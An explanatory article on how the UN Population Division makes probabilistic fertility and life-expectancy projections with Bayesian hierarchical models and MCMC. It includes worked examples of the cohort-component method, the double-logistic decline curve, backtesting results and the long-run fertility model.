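# Probabilistic population forecasting with Bayesian MCMC: how the UN projects fertility and life expectancy, and how its forecasts compare with expert judgement

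## What a population projection is, and what it means to put probabilities on it

A population projection is a calculation of how many people of each age and sex will live in a place at future dates, given stated assumptions about births, deaths and migration. The United Nations Population Division publishes the most widely used projections, which cover every country, in its series *World Population Prospects* (WPP). Each edition is called a "revision". Governments use these figures to plan schools and pension systems, and climate researchers use them in their models. For decades the UN gave one central projection for each country, along with a higher and a lower one. Since July 2014 it has also published ranges that should contain the future population with a stated probability, derived from Bayesian statistical models of fertility and life expectancy.

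Population projections rely mainly on two summary measures. The total fertility rate (TFR) is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and gave birth at the age-specific rates of one period. Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years newborns would live if they faced the death rates of one period at every age. Both measures describe a period rather than a real generation. If women start having children later, the TFR falls for a while even if each woman ends up with as many children as her mother had. Where mortality is low, a generation just replaces itself at a TFR of about 2.1, called the replacement level. This figure exceeds two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children.

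### The cohort-component method

All the UN's country projections rest on one accounting identity:

P(t+1) = P(t) + births − deaths + net migration

Here P(t) is the population at the start of a period, and net migration is the number of immigrants minus the number of emigrants. The cohort-component method applies this identity to each age group separately, one period at a time. Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, describe a simplified version that includes only women. A small invented population shows how it works.

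This example projects a population of 2,800 women and girls, in four age groups, forward in steps of 20 years. In each step, 98 per cent of those under 20, 95 per cent of those aged 20–39 and 80 per cent of those aged 40–59 survive into the next group. Of the women aged 60 or over, 30 per cent are still alive at the end of the step. Every 100 girls who are under 20 at the start of a step have 48 daughters who are alive at its end, and every 100 women aged 20–39 at the start have 40. Migration adds 20 women to the 20–39 group.

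The new youngest group is then 0.48 × 1,000 + 0.40 × 800 = 800. The 20–39 group is 0.98 × 1,000 + 20 = 1,000, the 40–59 group is 0.95 × 800 = 760, and the oldest is 0.80 × 600 + 0.30 × 400 = 600. The second step repeats the arithmetic on these numbers, and the youngest group becomes 0.48 × 800 + 0.40 × 1,000 = 784.

| Age | Start | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 40 years, with half a child fewer per woman |
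|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 1,000 | 800 | 784 | 494 |
| 20–39 | 800 | 1,000 | 804 | 590 |
| 40–59 | 600 | 760 | 950 | 950 |
| 60 and over | 400 | 600 | 788 | 788 |
| Total | 2,800 | 3,160 | 3,326 | 2,822 |

A woman in this population who lives through her childbearing years has about 0.88 surviving daughters, so she does not replace herself. The total still grows by 19 per cent in 40 years, because large young groups move into ages that smaller groups held before them. Demographers call this momentum. The last column lowers only fertility, by half a child per woman (to 35 and 29 surviving daughters per 100). This reduces the number of girls under 20 by more than a third but does not change the number of women over 40, who were all born before the start. A 2016 review, *Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes*, attributes the short-run predictability of populations largely to their present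 age structure. The uncertainty widens as people not yet born make up more of the total.

The UN's calculation has the same form but far more detail. According to the methodology report of the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, it follows both sexes by single year of age up to 130, in one-year steps, for 237 countries and areas. It starts from a base population on 1 January 1950 and ends on 1 January 2101. The first 74 years are estimates of the past, which analysts adjust until births, deaths and migration agree with the census counts.

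The uncertainty comes from the rates that go into this arithmetic, not from the arithmetic itself. Raftery and colleagues call projecting those rates "the hard part". The UN first projects the TFR and life expectancy, then converts each into rates by age.

### High and low variants

The last column of the table imitates the UN's long-standing high and low variants, which set every country's TFR half a child above or below the medium variant. The 2024 revision phases this difference in, with 0.25 of a child in 2024–2028, 0.4 in 2029–2033 and 0.5 from 2034 on. Once the difference reaches 0.5, a country with 2.1 children per woman in the medium variant has 2.6 in the high variant and 1.6 in the low.

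Raftery and colleagues write that the UN's variants have "no probabilistic interpretation", but users easily read the two variants as the limits of what could happen. *Dimensions of global population projections*, a review from 2010, describes variants of this kind as meant to cover a "plausible range", but the UN never stated how plausible that range was. The half child is a round number that shows how sensitive a population is to fertility, and nobody derived it from a record of how far fertility has differed from earlier forecasts.

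The half child is also the same for every country, although some countries are much harder to forecast than others. *The United Nations Probabilistic Population Projections* (Alkema, Gerland and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Burkina Faso, where women had 6.1 children on average in 2005–2010. The UN's statistical model projected a TFR of 2.1 there by the end of the century, with an 80 per cent chance that it would lie between 1.5 and 3.0. For the population in 2100, the central figure was 75 million and the 80 per cent range was 41 to 126 million, much wider than the gap between the low and high variants. In Egypt the fertility variants happened to fall close to the model's 80 per cent limits, but a user could not have known from the variants alone that they matched the model's range better there than in Burkina Faso.

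For the world as a whole, the half-child variants instead overstate the uncertainty. The high variant assumes that fertility in every country exceeds its medium path by half a child at once and stays there until 2100, but surprises in different countries partly cancel out. Wilmoth, then director of the Population Division, concluded in *Global population projections by the United Nations* (2015) that the variants overstate the uncertainty for the world and for some countries with a TFR below 2, and understate it for countries with a TFR above 3. The variants also keep mortality and migration at their medium values, so they leave out the uncertainty about both.

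### Prediction intervals and calibration

*Norway's Uncertain Demographic Future* (Keilman, Pham and Hetland, 2001) describes a prediction interval as a range of possible outcomes and a probability attached to that range. The UN publishes 80 and 95 per cent intervals, which it calculates from trajectories, each a simulated future path of a rate or a population. With 2,000 trajectories for a country, the analyst sorts the 2,000 values for a given year and removes the lowest 200 and the highest 200. The range of the remaining values is the 80 per cent interval for that year. The analyst calculates each year's interval separately, so a single trajectory can fall outside the interval in one decade and return in the next.

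In the Norwegian study, Keilman and colleagues also compared the assumptions in Statistics Norway's forecasts with the predictions of time-series models to estimate how likely the official ranges were to contain the true value. For the TFR, the estimated chance was 46 per cent in 2010, 31 per cent in 2030 and 24 per cent in 2050, while for life expectancy in 2050 it was just over 60 per cent. Statistics Norway did not indicate that the ranges it published together had such different probabilities.

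Stated probabilities make a forecast testable. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster issues 80 per cent intervals for 200 countries, about 160 of them should contain the value later observed. If only 110 do, the intervals were too narrow and the forecaster was overconfident, while 198 would mean they were too wide. (The UN's own glossary uses "calibration" to mean adjusting a model's output to match observed data.) Intervals can be well calibrated on average across the world and still be too wide to be useful for planning schools. The 200 countries are also not 200 separate tests, because a pandemic can push many of them out of their intervals in the same year. Statisticians can run a first check without waiting decades by hiding the latter part of the historical record from a model, having it forecast those years, and counting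 how many of its intervals contain the observed values.

Demographers have estimated uncertainty from three sources, which Keilman, Pham and Hetland review and then combine for Norway in *Why population forecasts should be probabilistic* (2002). The first is the record of past forecast errors. If forecasts made 20 years ahead have typically missed by a certain margin, the next one probably will too. The second is a time-series model, which describes statistically how a rate has moved from one period to the next. The analyst runs the model forward with random shocks of the size seen before. The third is expert opinion, in which specialists state the range they expect. *Developing and implementing the UN's probabilistic population projections* (Alexander and Raftery, 2024) traces the use of past errors to Nathan Keyfitz in 1981, a time-series method to Ronald Lee and Shripad Tuljapurkar in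 1994, and the expert-based projections of the 1990s to Wolfgang Lutz, Warren Sanderson and Sergei Scherbov. The UN's method is mainly a time-series method, though it uses expert knowledge in places.

### Bayesian updating and hierarchical models

In Bayesian statistics, a probability distribution expresses what one believes about an unknown quantity. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which may be very broad, and uses data to revise it into a posterior distribution. The revision gives more weight to values that would have made the observed data likely and less to the others. Alkema and colleagues illustrate this with the largest five-year fall in the TFR to expect while a country moves from high to low fertility. A wide range of values seems possible before any data come in, and a long record of actual falls narrows that range.

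Many countries lack a long record. The UN describes the pace of fertility decline with a double-logistic curve, the sum of two S-shaped functions, which has five parameters for each country. Raftery and colleagues point out that most countries had at most 12 five-year periods of data for estimating these parameters, and a country at the beginning of its decline has only one or two relevant periods. Very different curves would fit such a record about equally well.

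A hierarchical model deals with this by treating each country's parameters as draws from a shared world distribution, and estimating that distribution and the parameters together. Suppose that in most countries the steepest five-year fall in fertility was between 0.3 and 0.7 children per woman, and that a country early in its decline has so far had a single fall of 0.1. Judged on that record alone, its decline looks likely to last a century or more. The hierarchical model instead projects that its steepest fall will come later and resemble those of other countries, with a wide margin of uncertainty. Statisticians call this use of other countries' data "borrowing strength". The estimates shift towards the country's own pattern as more data arrive, and for countries that already have plentiful data, they depend mostly on those data.

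If a country really is unlike the rest, this borrowing will pull its projection towards the world pattern until its own record is long enough to outweigh that pattern. And if all countries enter unprecedented conditions, none will have relevant experience for the model to borrow. The UN Population Division acknowledges that its fertility projections implicitly assume that the conditions behind past declines will persist.

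The model is too large for its posterior distribution to have a simple formula, so a computer draws samples from the distribution using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits values in proportion to their probability. Each sample gives one possible curve for a country. The UN adds random departures from that curve in each period to produce a trajectory.

### How the UN adopted the method

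The UN Population Division, founded in 1946, issued its first projections in 1951, for the world and large regions only. The Division says it has projected countries by the cohort-component method since the 1963 revision, while Wilmoth says the UN began projecting individual countries in 1968. Until the 2008 revision, the projections were deterministic, meaning the same inputs always gave the same answer. For each country, an analyst chose one of three ready-made patterns of fertility decline and one of five patterns of rising life expectancy. In these projections, fertility in every country eventually settled at 1.85 children per woman. Keyfitz had called for probabilities in population projections in 1972, and in 1986 M. A. El-Badry and Shigemi Kono called for them in the UN's projections in particular.

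The change began in July 2004, when Thomas Buettner, then assistant director of the Division, contacted Adrian Raftery, a statistician at the University of Washington. Raftery had worked on the population dynamics of bowhead whales for the International Whaling Commission, and Tuljapurkar had suggested that someone with that experience might be able to do similar work on human populations. The US National Institutes of Health funded the project in 2006. By December 2009 a fertility model was ready for a meeting of experts. Raftery recalls in the interview with Alexander that they supported it almost unanimously.

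The 2010 revision took its medium fertility paths from the new model. It was also the first standard revision to project every country to 2100, according to the preface in the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects*. The probabilistic fertility results came out separately, which gave other demographers time to object. They objected to the model's assumption that fertility would fluctuate around 2.1 children in the long run. This assumption raised the projections for many countries, and the team changed it for the 2012 revision, which also included the Division's first probabilistic projections of mortality. In July 2014 the UN issued its first official probabilistic population projections for all countries. Some accounts, including Raftery and Ševčíková's *Probabilistic population forecasting* (2023), count from 2015 instead, when the probabilities became part of the main revision.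 Wilmoth could then report a 95 per cent interval of 9.5 to 13.3 billion people for 2100 and a chance of about 23 per cent that world population would stabilise within the century, neither of which the half-child variants could have provided.

In 2022 the Division replaced five-year age groups and periods with single years, and began to allow for errors in estimates of past fertility in its fertility model. The 2024 revision, the twenty-eighth, was released on 11 July 2024 and added a probabilistic model of migration for all countries. The United Nations (2024) then expected world population to rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and its figure for 2100 was about 700 million lower than it had anticipated a decade earlier. The Division still listed this revision as its flagship report in 2026. The next should appear in mid-2027, according to Engelman (2026),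 in *Demographic and Contraceptive Research Technology and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics*.

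## The curve for falling fertility

For a country whose fertility is still falling, the UN's model calculates the expected fall in the TFR over the next period from its current level, then repeats the calculation from the new level. Alkema, Raftery and colleagues (2011) set out this model in *Probabilistic Projections of the Total Fertility Rate for All Countries* and fitted it to the UN's five-year estimates for 196 countries between 1950 and 2010. They divided each country's history into three phases. In Phase I, fertility is high and fluctuates, often around six or seven children per woman. Phase II is the decline to low fertility, and Phase III is the low-fertility period that follows. Most demographers accept this sequence, but they still disagree about whether education, lower child mortality, contraceptive programmes or new ideas about family size cause the decline. The model uses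 only the sequence, so it does not depend on the cause. Fertility had begun to fall in every country by the time of the study, so projections needed no model of Phase I.

### Dating the start of the decline

The Phase II model uses only the changes after a country's fertility decline began, so the analyst needs a rule for dating the start. Other demographers had proposed using a 5 per cent fall as the sign. Alkema and colleagues found that this would date the start in Mozambique to 1995–2000, although fertility there had been falling slowly for much longer. Their own rule uses the most recent local peak in TFR that lies within half a child of the country's highest recorded TFR. If that peak is above 5.5 children, the decline starts there. If it is lower, the model places the start before 1950, when the UN's series begins, because fertility had most likely been higher before then.

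In an invented series, fertility over six successive five-year periods is 6.6, 6.9, 6.6, 6.7, 6.2 and 5.8 children per woman. The highest value is 6.9, but the later peak of 6.7 is within half a child of it, so the decline starts in the fourth period. If the third and fourth values were 6.2 and 6.3, the later peak would be 0.6 below the highest value, and the decline would start in the second period. Revising two old estimates by 0.4 of a child can therefore move the start by ten years.

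Phase II ends once the TFR has risen in two successive five-year periods while staying below 2. *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate* (Liu, Ševčíková and Raftery, 2023) describes an annual version of the model, which the UN has used since 2022. This version keeps the rule for when Phase II starts but applies it to peaks in single years, which can give a different start date.

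### The double-logistic function

When Alkema and colleagues plotted each country's five-year falls against its TFR, the falls tended to grow at first and then shrink as fertility became low. They wrote the TFR in the next period as

f(t+1) = f(t) − g(f(t)) + ε(t)

Here f(t) is the TFR now, g is the expected fall at that level, and ε is the distortion term, a random departure whose typical size depends on the level of fertility. The expected fall is the difference between two S-shaped logistic curves:

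g(f) = d / (1 + exp[−(2 ln 9 / Δ3)(f − Δ4 − Δ3/2)]) − d / (1 + exp[−(2 ln 9 / Δ1)(f − U + Δ1/2)])

U stands for Δ1 + Δ2 + Δ3 + Δ4, the TFR at which the decline starts. The curve in the first term rises from almost zero at low fertility to d at higher fertility. The curve in the second term also rises to d, but at higher TFRs, and subtracting it brings the expected fall back towards zero near U, which gives the result a hump shape. The factor 2 ln 9 makes each curve rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its height over a span of Δ3 children in the first term and Δ1 in the second. Below a TFR of 1, the model sets the expected fall to zero.

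| Parameter | What it controls | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ1 | Range of the TFR over which the decline speeds up | 2 (from 7 to 5) |
| Δ2 | Range over which the decline is fastest, at 80 to 100 per cent of d | 1.5 (from 5 to 3.5) |
| Δ3 | Range over which the decline slows down | 1.5 (from 3.5 to 2) |
| Δ4 | TFR at which the expected fall is down to about 10 per cent of d | 2 |
| d | Upper limit of the expected five-year fall | 1 child |

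At a TFR of 5, the exponent in the first term is −(4.39/1.5) × (5 − 2 − 0.75) = −6.6, and the term equals 0.999. The exponent in the second term is −(4.39/2) × (5 − 7 + 1) = 2.2, and the term equals 0.10. The expected fall is therefore 0.90 of a child over five years. The same calculation at other levels gives:

| TFR | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected five-year fall | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

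The fall never quite reaches d, because the two curves overlap slightly even at the top of the hump.

If the distortions are all zero, a country that starts at 7 children and follows this curve is still at 6.4 after 20 years. It reaches 5.1 after 35 years, 2.4 after 50 and 2.0 after 60, so more than half of the decline takes place between years 35 and 50. A demographer who saw only the first 20 years would have four five-year falls of between 0.1 and 0.2 of a child, and could infer almost nothing from them about how high the hump will be.

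### Bounds on the parameters, and the world distributions

In the hierarchical model, each country's parameters come from world distributions, and Alkema and colleagues chose normal distributions for these. A normal distribution covers every number from minus to plus infinity, though, and a maximum fall of minus one child would make no sense. The model therefore applies the normal distribution to a transformed parameter:

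d* = ln[(d − 0.25) / (2.5 − d)]

A maximum fall of 1 child gives d* = ln(0.75/1.5) = −0.69. Conversely, any value of d* gives a maximum fall between 0.25 and 2.5 children. The upper bound is somewhat above the fastest decline on record, about two children in five years in China. Liu and colleagues divided both bounds by five for the annual version, to 0.05 and 0.5 of a child per year.

A transformation of the same form keeps Δ4 between 1 and 2.5 children. Every country's decline must therefore slow to a tenth of its maximum pace somewhere in that range. This assumption about where declines end cannot be tested with data from a country early in its decline.

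The model expresses the other three ranges as shares of the distance between U and Δ4 (0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in the example). Each share is exp(γi) / [exp(γ1) + exp(γ2) + exp(γ3)], so the shares are positive and add up to one for any values of the γs. Each γ has its own normal world distribution. U is the TFR at the start of the decline if that start falls within the observation period. Otherwise the model estimates U as well.

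A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how the model weights a country's own record against the world pattern. In this example, the world distribution of d* has a mean of −0.7, which corresponds to a maximum fall of 1.0 child, and a standard deviation of 0.5. One country's few observations give an estimate of −1.8, or 0.57 of a child, with a standard error of 1.0. Bayes' theorem weights each source by the inverse of its variance, so the world mean counts four times as much as the country's data. The combined estimate is −0.92, or 0.89 of a child. If later data reduce the standard error to 0.2, the country's data count about six times as much as the world mean, and the combined estimate becomes 0.61 of a child. How far the model moves a country's estimate toward the world mean also depends on how much countries differ from each other, which the model estimates from the data.

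Thailand and India both have long records, but their curves differ. Alkema and colleagues estimated that Thailand's expected fall peaked at about 1 child per five years and India's at about 0.4. Mozambique had completed only a small part of its decline, and that part was slow. Its 95 per cent interval included curves whose maximum fall ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8 of a child per five years. Mozambican women had 5.1 children on average in 2005–2010. The model's median for 2045–2050 was 2.6, with an 80 per cent interval of 1.9 to 3.4.

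The hierarchy has only two levels, country and world. With a regional level, the estimates for Mozambique would draw more on data from its neighbours than on data from Thailand, but the authors decided against one because neighbours can differ sharply. In Zimbabwe, for example, which borders Mozambique, fertility had fallen fast from the start.

### The three fixed curves

Before 2010, UN analysts used three ready-made patterns, which were also double-logistic curves. They were called "slow-slow", "fast-slow" and "fast-fast", after the pace of the earlier and later parts of the decline. According to Pelletier (2021), in *A sensitivity analysis of the projected median fertility trajectories*, analysts mostly chose slow-slow for high-fertility countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa, and hardly ever chose fast-fast.

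The three curves covered too little of the variation between countries. None of them fitted both Thailand and India, and all of them overestimated the falls in Mozambique's fertility. They also had fertility falling fastest only when the TFR reached about 5, whereas in the average world curve estimated by Alkema and colleagues, the pace rises steeply soon after the decline begins. The worked example above starts slowly, like the older curves. For Mozambique in 2045–2050, the old method gave 2.4 children, 0.2 below the new median, while the US Census Bureau projected 3.2. For the same period, the new medians averaged 2.8 children across the countries of Western Africa, compared with 2.5 under the old method. In Northern Africa, where fertility had fallen quickly, they averaged 1.7, compared with 1.9.

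Giving each country its own curve makes the projections more sensitive to that country's estimates, including any errors in them. Pelletier, who works at the UN Population Division and co-wrote the 2011 paper, examined this in the 2019 revision. Afghanistan and Côte d'Ivoire had almost the same TFR in 2015–2020, at 4.6 and 4.7 children, but the median projections for 2045–2050 were 2.3 for Afghanistan and 3.4 for Côte d'Ivoire. The three fixed curves, all started from 4.6 children, differ by less than that. Afghanistan's latest data were from 2014, so the UN had to fill in a value for 2015–2020, and this value probably made the projected decline steeper.

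Pelletier raised Angola's fertility estimates for 1950–1970, a period for which the country has no fertility data, and left every later value unchanged. This moved the start of the decline and substantially shifted the projection for the present century. In Uganda, a 2014 census implied 5.8 children per woman, and a 2016 survey implied 5.4. The survey came out between two revisions, and the projected population for 2100 dropped from 214 million to 137 million. Changes in estimated and projected fertility explained 93 per cent of the difference. When Pelletier applied the fast-slow curve to the two data points instead, the projections for 2100 differed by 20 million rather than 77 million.

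Pelletier recommends changing the rule for the start of the decline and, where data are poor, giving less weight to a country's own record, for example by estimating one curve for a group of similar countries. The case for giving the record less weight is strong where it consists partly of guesses, as in Angola, but weaker in general, because the analysis compares projections with one another and not with what happened later. The fixed curves gave steadier results partly because they ignored most of a country's history, which does carry information. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) cites a 1990 finding by Bos and Bulatao that in the middle of the transition, the pace of past decline predicted the pace of later decline, while socioeconomic indicators were poor predictors at best.

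The annual version of the model partly addresses the problem by treating past fertility as uncertain, so each simulated future starts from a different version of the past. When surveys and censuses disagree, as they did in Uganda, the interval widens. Previously, such disagreement could shift the whole projection from one revision to the next. The 2024 revision still uses the peaks in the estimated series to date the start of each decline.

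### Does the level of fertility set the pace?

With a given set of parameters, the expected fall depends only on the TFR. A country at 4 children has the same expected fall whether it reached that level in 1975 or 2015, and whether or not its girls go to school. Alkema and colleagues accepted that information on economic development and other causes might improve the projections. But using it would require forecasting those causes many decades ahead, which they thought was arguably harder than forecasting fertility itself.

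Evidence from before the model existed supports part of the assumption. Bos and Bulatao observed that fertility decline slowed as countries approached replacement level, and that the fall from 3 children per woman to about 2 took 15 years on average. The same fall takes about as long on the curve in the worked example.

The relation between level and pace also appears to change over time. Alkema and colleagues fitted their model to data up to 1995 and forecast the years after. For 1995–2000, 19 per cent of outcomes were below the 80 per cent intervals and 4 per cent above, instead of about 10 per cent on each side, so fertility had fallen faster than the model projected. In a later test with data from before 2003, Susmann and Alkema (2024), in *Flexible modeling of demographic transition processes with a Bayesian hierarchical B-splines model*, found 0.6 per cent of outcomes below and 15 per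 cent above. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different revisions of the UN's estimates and different sets of countries. Still, if the same curves had applied throughout, the misses should not have shifted from mostly below the intervals to mostly above them.

In annual data, Liu and colleagues found that a country's departures from its curve were strongly correlated from one year to the next, with a coefficient of about 0.7 in some major countries. With that coefficient, if fertility falls 0.10 faster than the curve implies in one year, the best guess is that it will fall 0.07 faster the next year. The fertility level alone is therefore not enough to predict the next year's fall, so the annual version of the model carries part of each departure forward. Only about a sixth of a departure is left after five years, which may be why the five-year version did not need this correction.

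### A curve with a free shape

Even if the pace depends only on the level, the double-logistic function may have the wrong shape. It has a single hump, so a decline can speed up once and slow down once. Susmann and Alkema replaced it with a B-spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots. The model estimates a weight for each piece, and more knots allow the shape to vary more. Each country's estimates still draw on data from other countries through a world distribution, which now describes the weights. As in the older model, the expected change is always a fall and approaches zero as the TFR nears 1.

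The shape of the curve might matter for countries like Zambia, where five-year falls in fertility had grown larger in recent periods. The spline matched this pattern but the median double-logistic curve did not, so the spline gave a lower projection. For Cameroon, Chad and Congo, the two models had nearly the same medians, and the spline's intervals were wider.

To compare the models, Susmann and Alkema hid all estimates from 2003, 2008 or 2013 onwards and checked the forecasts against each country's most recent value. The table shows the results for the spline with four knots, the version they chose for their projections.

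| Data hidden from | Model | Below 80% interval | Inside | Above | Interval width (children) | Median absolute error (children) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Double-logistic | 0.6% | 84.5% | 14.9% | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| 2003 | Spline | 3.7% | 85.1% | 11.2% | 1.16 | 0.21 |
| 2008 | Double-logistic | 1.9% | 87.6% | 10.6% | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 2008 | Spline | 3.7% | 87.6% | 8.7% | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| 2013 | Double-logistic | 2.5% | 93.8% | 3.7% | 0.53 | 0.04 |
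| 2013 | Spline | 2.5% | 95.0% | 2.5% | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The spline had the smaller typical error only in the longest test. In the test from 2013, its median error was about 50 per cent larger than the double-logistic model's. In the longer tests, the outcomes outside the spline's intervals were split more evenly between above and below, but its intervals were also 14 to 19 per cent wider, even though both models' intervals already contained more than 80 per cent of outcomes. The comparison is also slightly biased towards the spline, because the authors used these same tests to choose among six numbers of knots. Both models did badly for Asia in the test from 2003, where the double-logistic intervals contained 74 per cent of outcomes and the spline's contained 72 per cent.

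These results give the UN little reason to abandon the double-logistic curve for forecasts a few years ahead. For longer forecasts, the upper limits of its intervals appear too low in Asia and Africa. In the test from 2003, 26 per cent of Asian outcomes were above the intervals.

### Stalled declines in Africa

A fertility decline stalls when the TFR stops falling while it is still well above replacement level. Under the double-logistic curve, the expected change is a fall in every period between the start and end of the decline, so a simulated stall occurs only when distortions happen to cancel the expected falls for several periods. The model also discards any simulated future in which the TFR rises above the level where the decline began. Alkema and colleagues included this limit to exclude futures in which the decline never gets under way.

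In the test from 2003, fertility in Africa was higher than the double-logistic model had projected. Susmann and Alkema report that 19.3 per cent of African outcomes lay above the 80 per cent intervals and none below. The median error was 0.31 of a child. The spline with four knots reduced the share above to 12.3 per cent and the median error to 0.21. The percentages correspond to 11 and 7 of 57 countries, so the improvement in coverage comes from four countries. About two thirds of the median error remained with the spline, so most of the error must come from something other than the double-logistic curve's single hump.

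Either a general slowdown after 2003 or full stalls in some countries would produce errors like these, and the test cannot distinguish between them. The test used data from the 2019 revision, and Pelletier notes that the revision's values for 2015–2020 rested on little or no actual data in most of the high-fertility countries. The test therefore partly compares the model's forecasts with the UN analysts' own estimates of recent fertility.

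Errors in the data can also make fertility appear to stall when it didn't. According to the UN's estimates at the time, China's TFR fell until the mid-1990s and then stayed at about 1.77 for some 15 years. Other researchers put it nearer 1.5, and Alkema and colleagues pointed out that a continued decline to 1.5 would have been closer to other countries' experience.

Data on contraceptive use provide separate evidence on the slowdown in Africa. In Kenya, the share of married women using modern methods stopped growing for a time around 2000 and then rose again. Susmann and Alkema fitted a spline to these data too, and the curve has two humps with a dip between them. The average curve for Eastern Africa has the same shape, which may reflect a slowdown in the 1990s and 2000s.

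A dip of this kind has two possible explanations. If growth in contraceptive use tends to pause at a certain level, other countries should expect a pause when they reach that level. But if something in the 1990s slowed growth in many countries at once, a model that ties the dip to a level will project pauses in countries where there is no reason to expect one. Susmann and Alkema suggest letting the curve change over time to capture slowdowns of the second kind. A forecaster would then also have to project how the curve will change.

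The UN Population Division says girls' education and contraceptive use are the two main factors that could speed up the remaining declines in fertility. It warns that its projections may prove too low if the spread of modern contraception slows, or if the desire for early marriage and large families persists or returns. The UN's medium projection does not explicitly forecast any of these changes.

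## Fertility after the decline has ended

The double-logistic curve describes falling fertility, so the UN uses a different model for Phase III, the period after the decline ends. This model already applies to most of Europe and to Japan and China. It also affects the projections for all other countries, because every simulated future eventually enters Phase III. Its central assumption is the level around which low fertility will settle, the one point other demographers challenged when the UN adopted the method in 2010.

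### Entering Phase III

Phase II ends and Phase III begins when the TFR rises in two successive five-year periods while still below 2. Phase III starts at the first rise, so if the five-year values are 1.8, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7, it starts in the period with 1.6. A single rise or a long spell at a constant level does not meet the condition. In the 2011 study by Alkema and colleagues, 20 countries met it: 18 in Europe, plus the United States and Singapore.

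The 2024 revision uses annual estimates, so it first averages them over five-year periods. The UN Population Division lists 39 countries and areas that had entered Phase III by 2023. The list does not include South Korea, nor does it include Singapore and the United Kingdom, which were both in the original 20. The rule depends only on past values, so a country can drop out only if the UN revises the country's estimates or averages them differently.

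The 2011 version applies a looser rule to simulated futures. A single rise, which may be only a random distortion, ends the decline once the TFR has fallen to Δ4, the level at which the expected fall is about a tenth of its maximum. At a TFR below 1, the expected fall is zero, so the TFR rises in about half of a country's simulated futures in the first five years, and these pass into Phase III whatever the country's history. After 15 years, only about one in eight is still in Phase II.

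### The model with a fixed long-run level

In Phase III, the TFR moves part of the way towards a long-run mean in each period, with a random error:

f(t+1) = μ + ρ[f(t) − μ] + e(t)

Here μ is the long-run mean, and ρ, the autoregressive parameter, is the share of the gap that remains after one period. The error e(t) has mean zero and standard deviation s. This is a first-order autoregressive model because the next value depends on the current one but not on any earlier ones. Alkema and colleagues fixed μ at 2.1, roughly replacement level. From 52 five-year changes in the 20 countries, they estimated ρ at 0.906 and s at 0.09 of a child. A model that also used earlier values would have needed more data than these countries had.

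A country with a TFR of 1.4 starts 0.7 below the mean. After five years the expected gap is 0.906 × 0.7 = 0.63, which gives a TFR of 1.47. After fifty years, or ten periods, it is 0.906¹⁰ × 0.7 = 0.26, which gives 1.84. The same three numbers also determine the intervals:

| Years ahead | Expected TFR | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.47 | 1.35–1.58 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 1.37–1.68 |
| 25 | 1.67 | 1.46–1.89 |
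| 50 | 1.84 | 1.59–2.09 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.73–2.27 |

Fertility recovers slowly, with half of the gap remaining after 35 years. In the first five years the expected rise of 0.07 is smaller than the typical error, so fertility has a 23 per cent chance of falling. The intervals widen quickly at first and then hardly at all, because the effect of each error shrinks by the factor ρ in every later period. The standard deviation approaches s/√(1 − ρ²), or 0.213. The long-run 80 per cent interval is therefore 2.1 ± 1.28 × 0.213, or 1.83 to 2.37, and the 95 per cent interval is 1.68 to 2.52.

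For the first half-century, these results differ little from those of the UN's earlier rule, which added 0.05 of a child every five years until the TFR reached 1.85. Under that rule, a country at 1.4 would have reached 1.85 after 45 years and stayed there, whereas the new model's projections continue towards 2.1. Italy's TFR was 1.38 in 2005–2010, and the new model's median projection was 1.76 for 2045–2050 and 1.97 for the end of the century.

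Italy's 80 per cent interval for fertility in 2045–2050 ran from 1.52 to 2.02. China's was almost twice as wide, from 1.08 to 2.03, although China started closer to replacement level, at 1.77. Unlike Italy, China had not yet entered Phase III, so its simulated futures differed in when the decline would end and how low fertility would fall before then.

The intervals for Europe are narrower than those of the Uncertain Population of Europe project, which based its ranges on past forecasting errors. For European countries with low fertility, the project's 80 per cent intervals averaged about 1.7 children wide, and those of Alkema and colleagues about 0.6. Alkema and colleagues reply that earlier forecasters greatly underestimated the pace of decline, and that their own model would have made much smaller errors. This is a fair point about forecasts made during the decline, but 52 five-year changes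 average 13 years per country, a short record for judging how far low fertility can drift in a century.

### A long-run level for each country

The value of 2.1 was an assumption, and few countries had come near it again after falling below it. According to Alkema and colleagues, only the United States had returned to replacement level, from about 1.75 in the mid-1970s. US fertility has fallen well below replacement level again since 2009.

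In 2012 the demographers Basten, Coleman and Gu argued that the UN's assumption of a rise in fertility did not suit South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan. All five statistical offices projected lower fertility than the UN did. Surveys of people's intentions showed no immediate wish for more children, and experts surveyed expected a smaller rise than the UN did. The three demographers also objected that the assumption came largely from European experience, which might not apply to East Asia.

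Raftery and colleagues did not fully accept this critique, but they changed the model to allow for it. Each country now has its own μ and ρ, drawn from world distributions that the model estimates from all Phase III countries. The world mean of μ has a uniform prior between 0 and 2.1. The upper limit is 2.1 because critics had only ever argued that this value was too high. The limit applies only to the world mean, so a single country can still have a higher long-run level.

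By then 21 countries were in Phase III. The change made little difference for 20 of them, but it lowered Singapore's long-run fertility level from 2.1 to 1.5. Raftery and colleagues took this as some support for the critique, since Singapore was the only one of the five East Asian economies with any Phase III data. The estimates also practically ruled out a world mean below 1.6.

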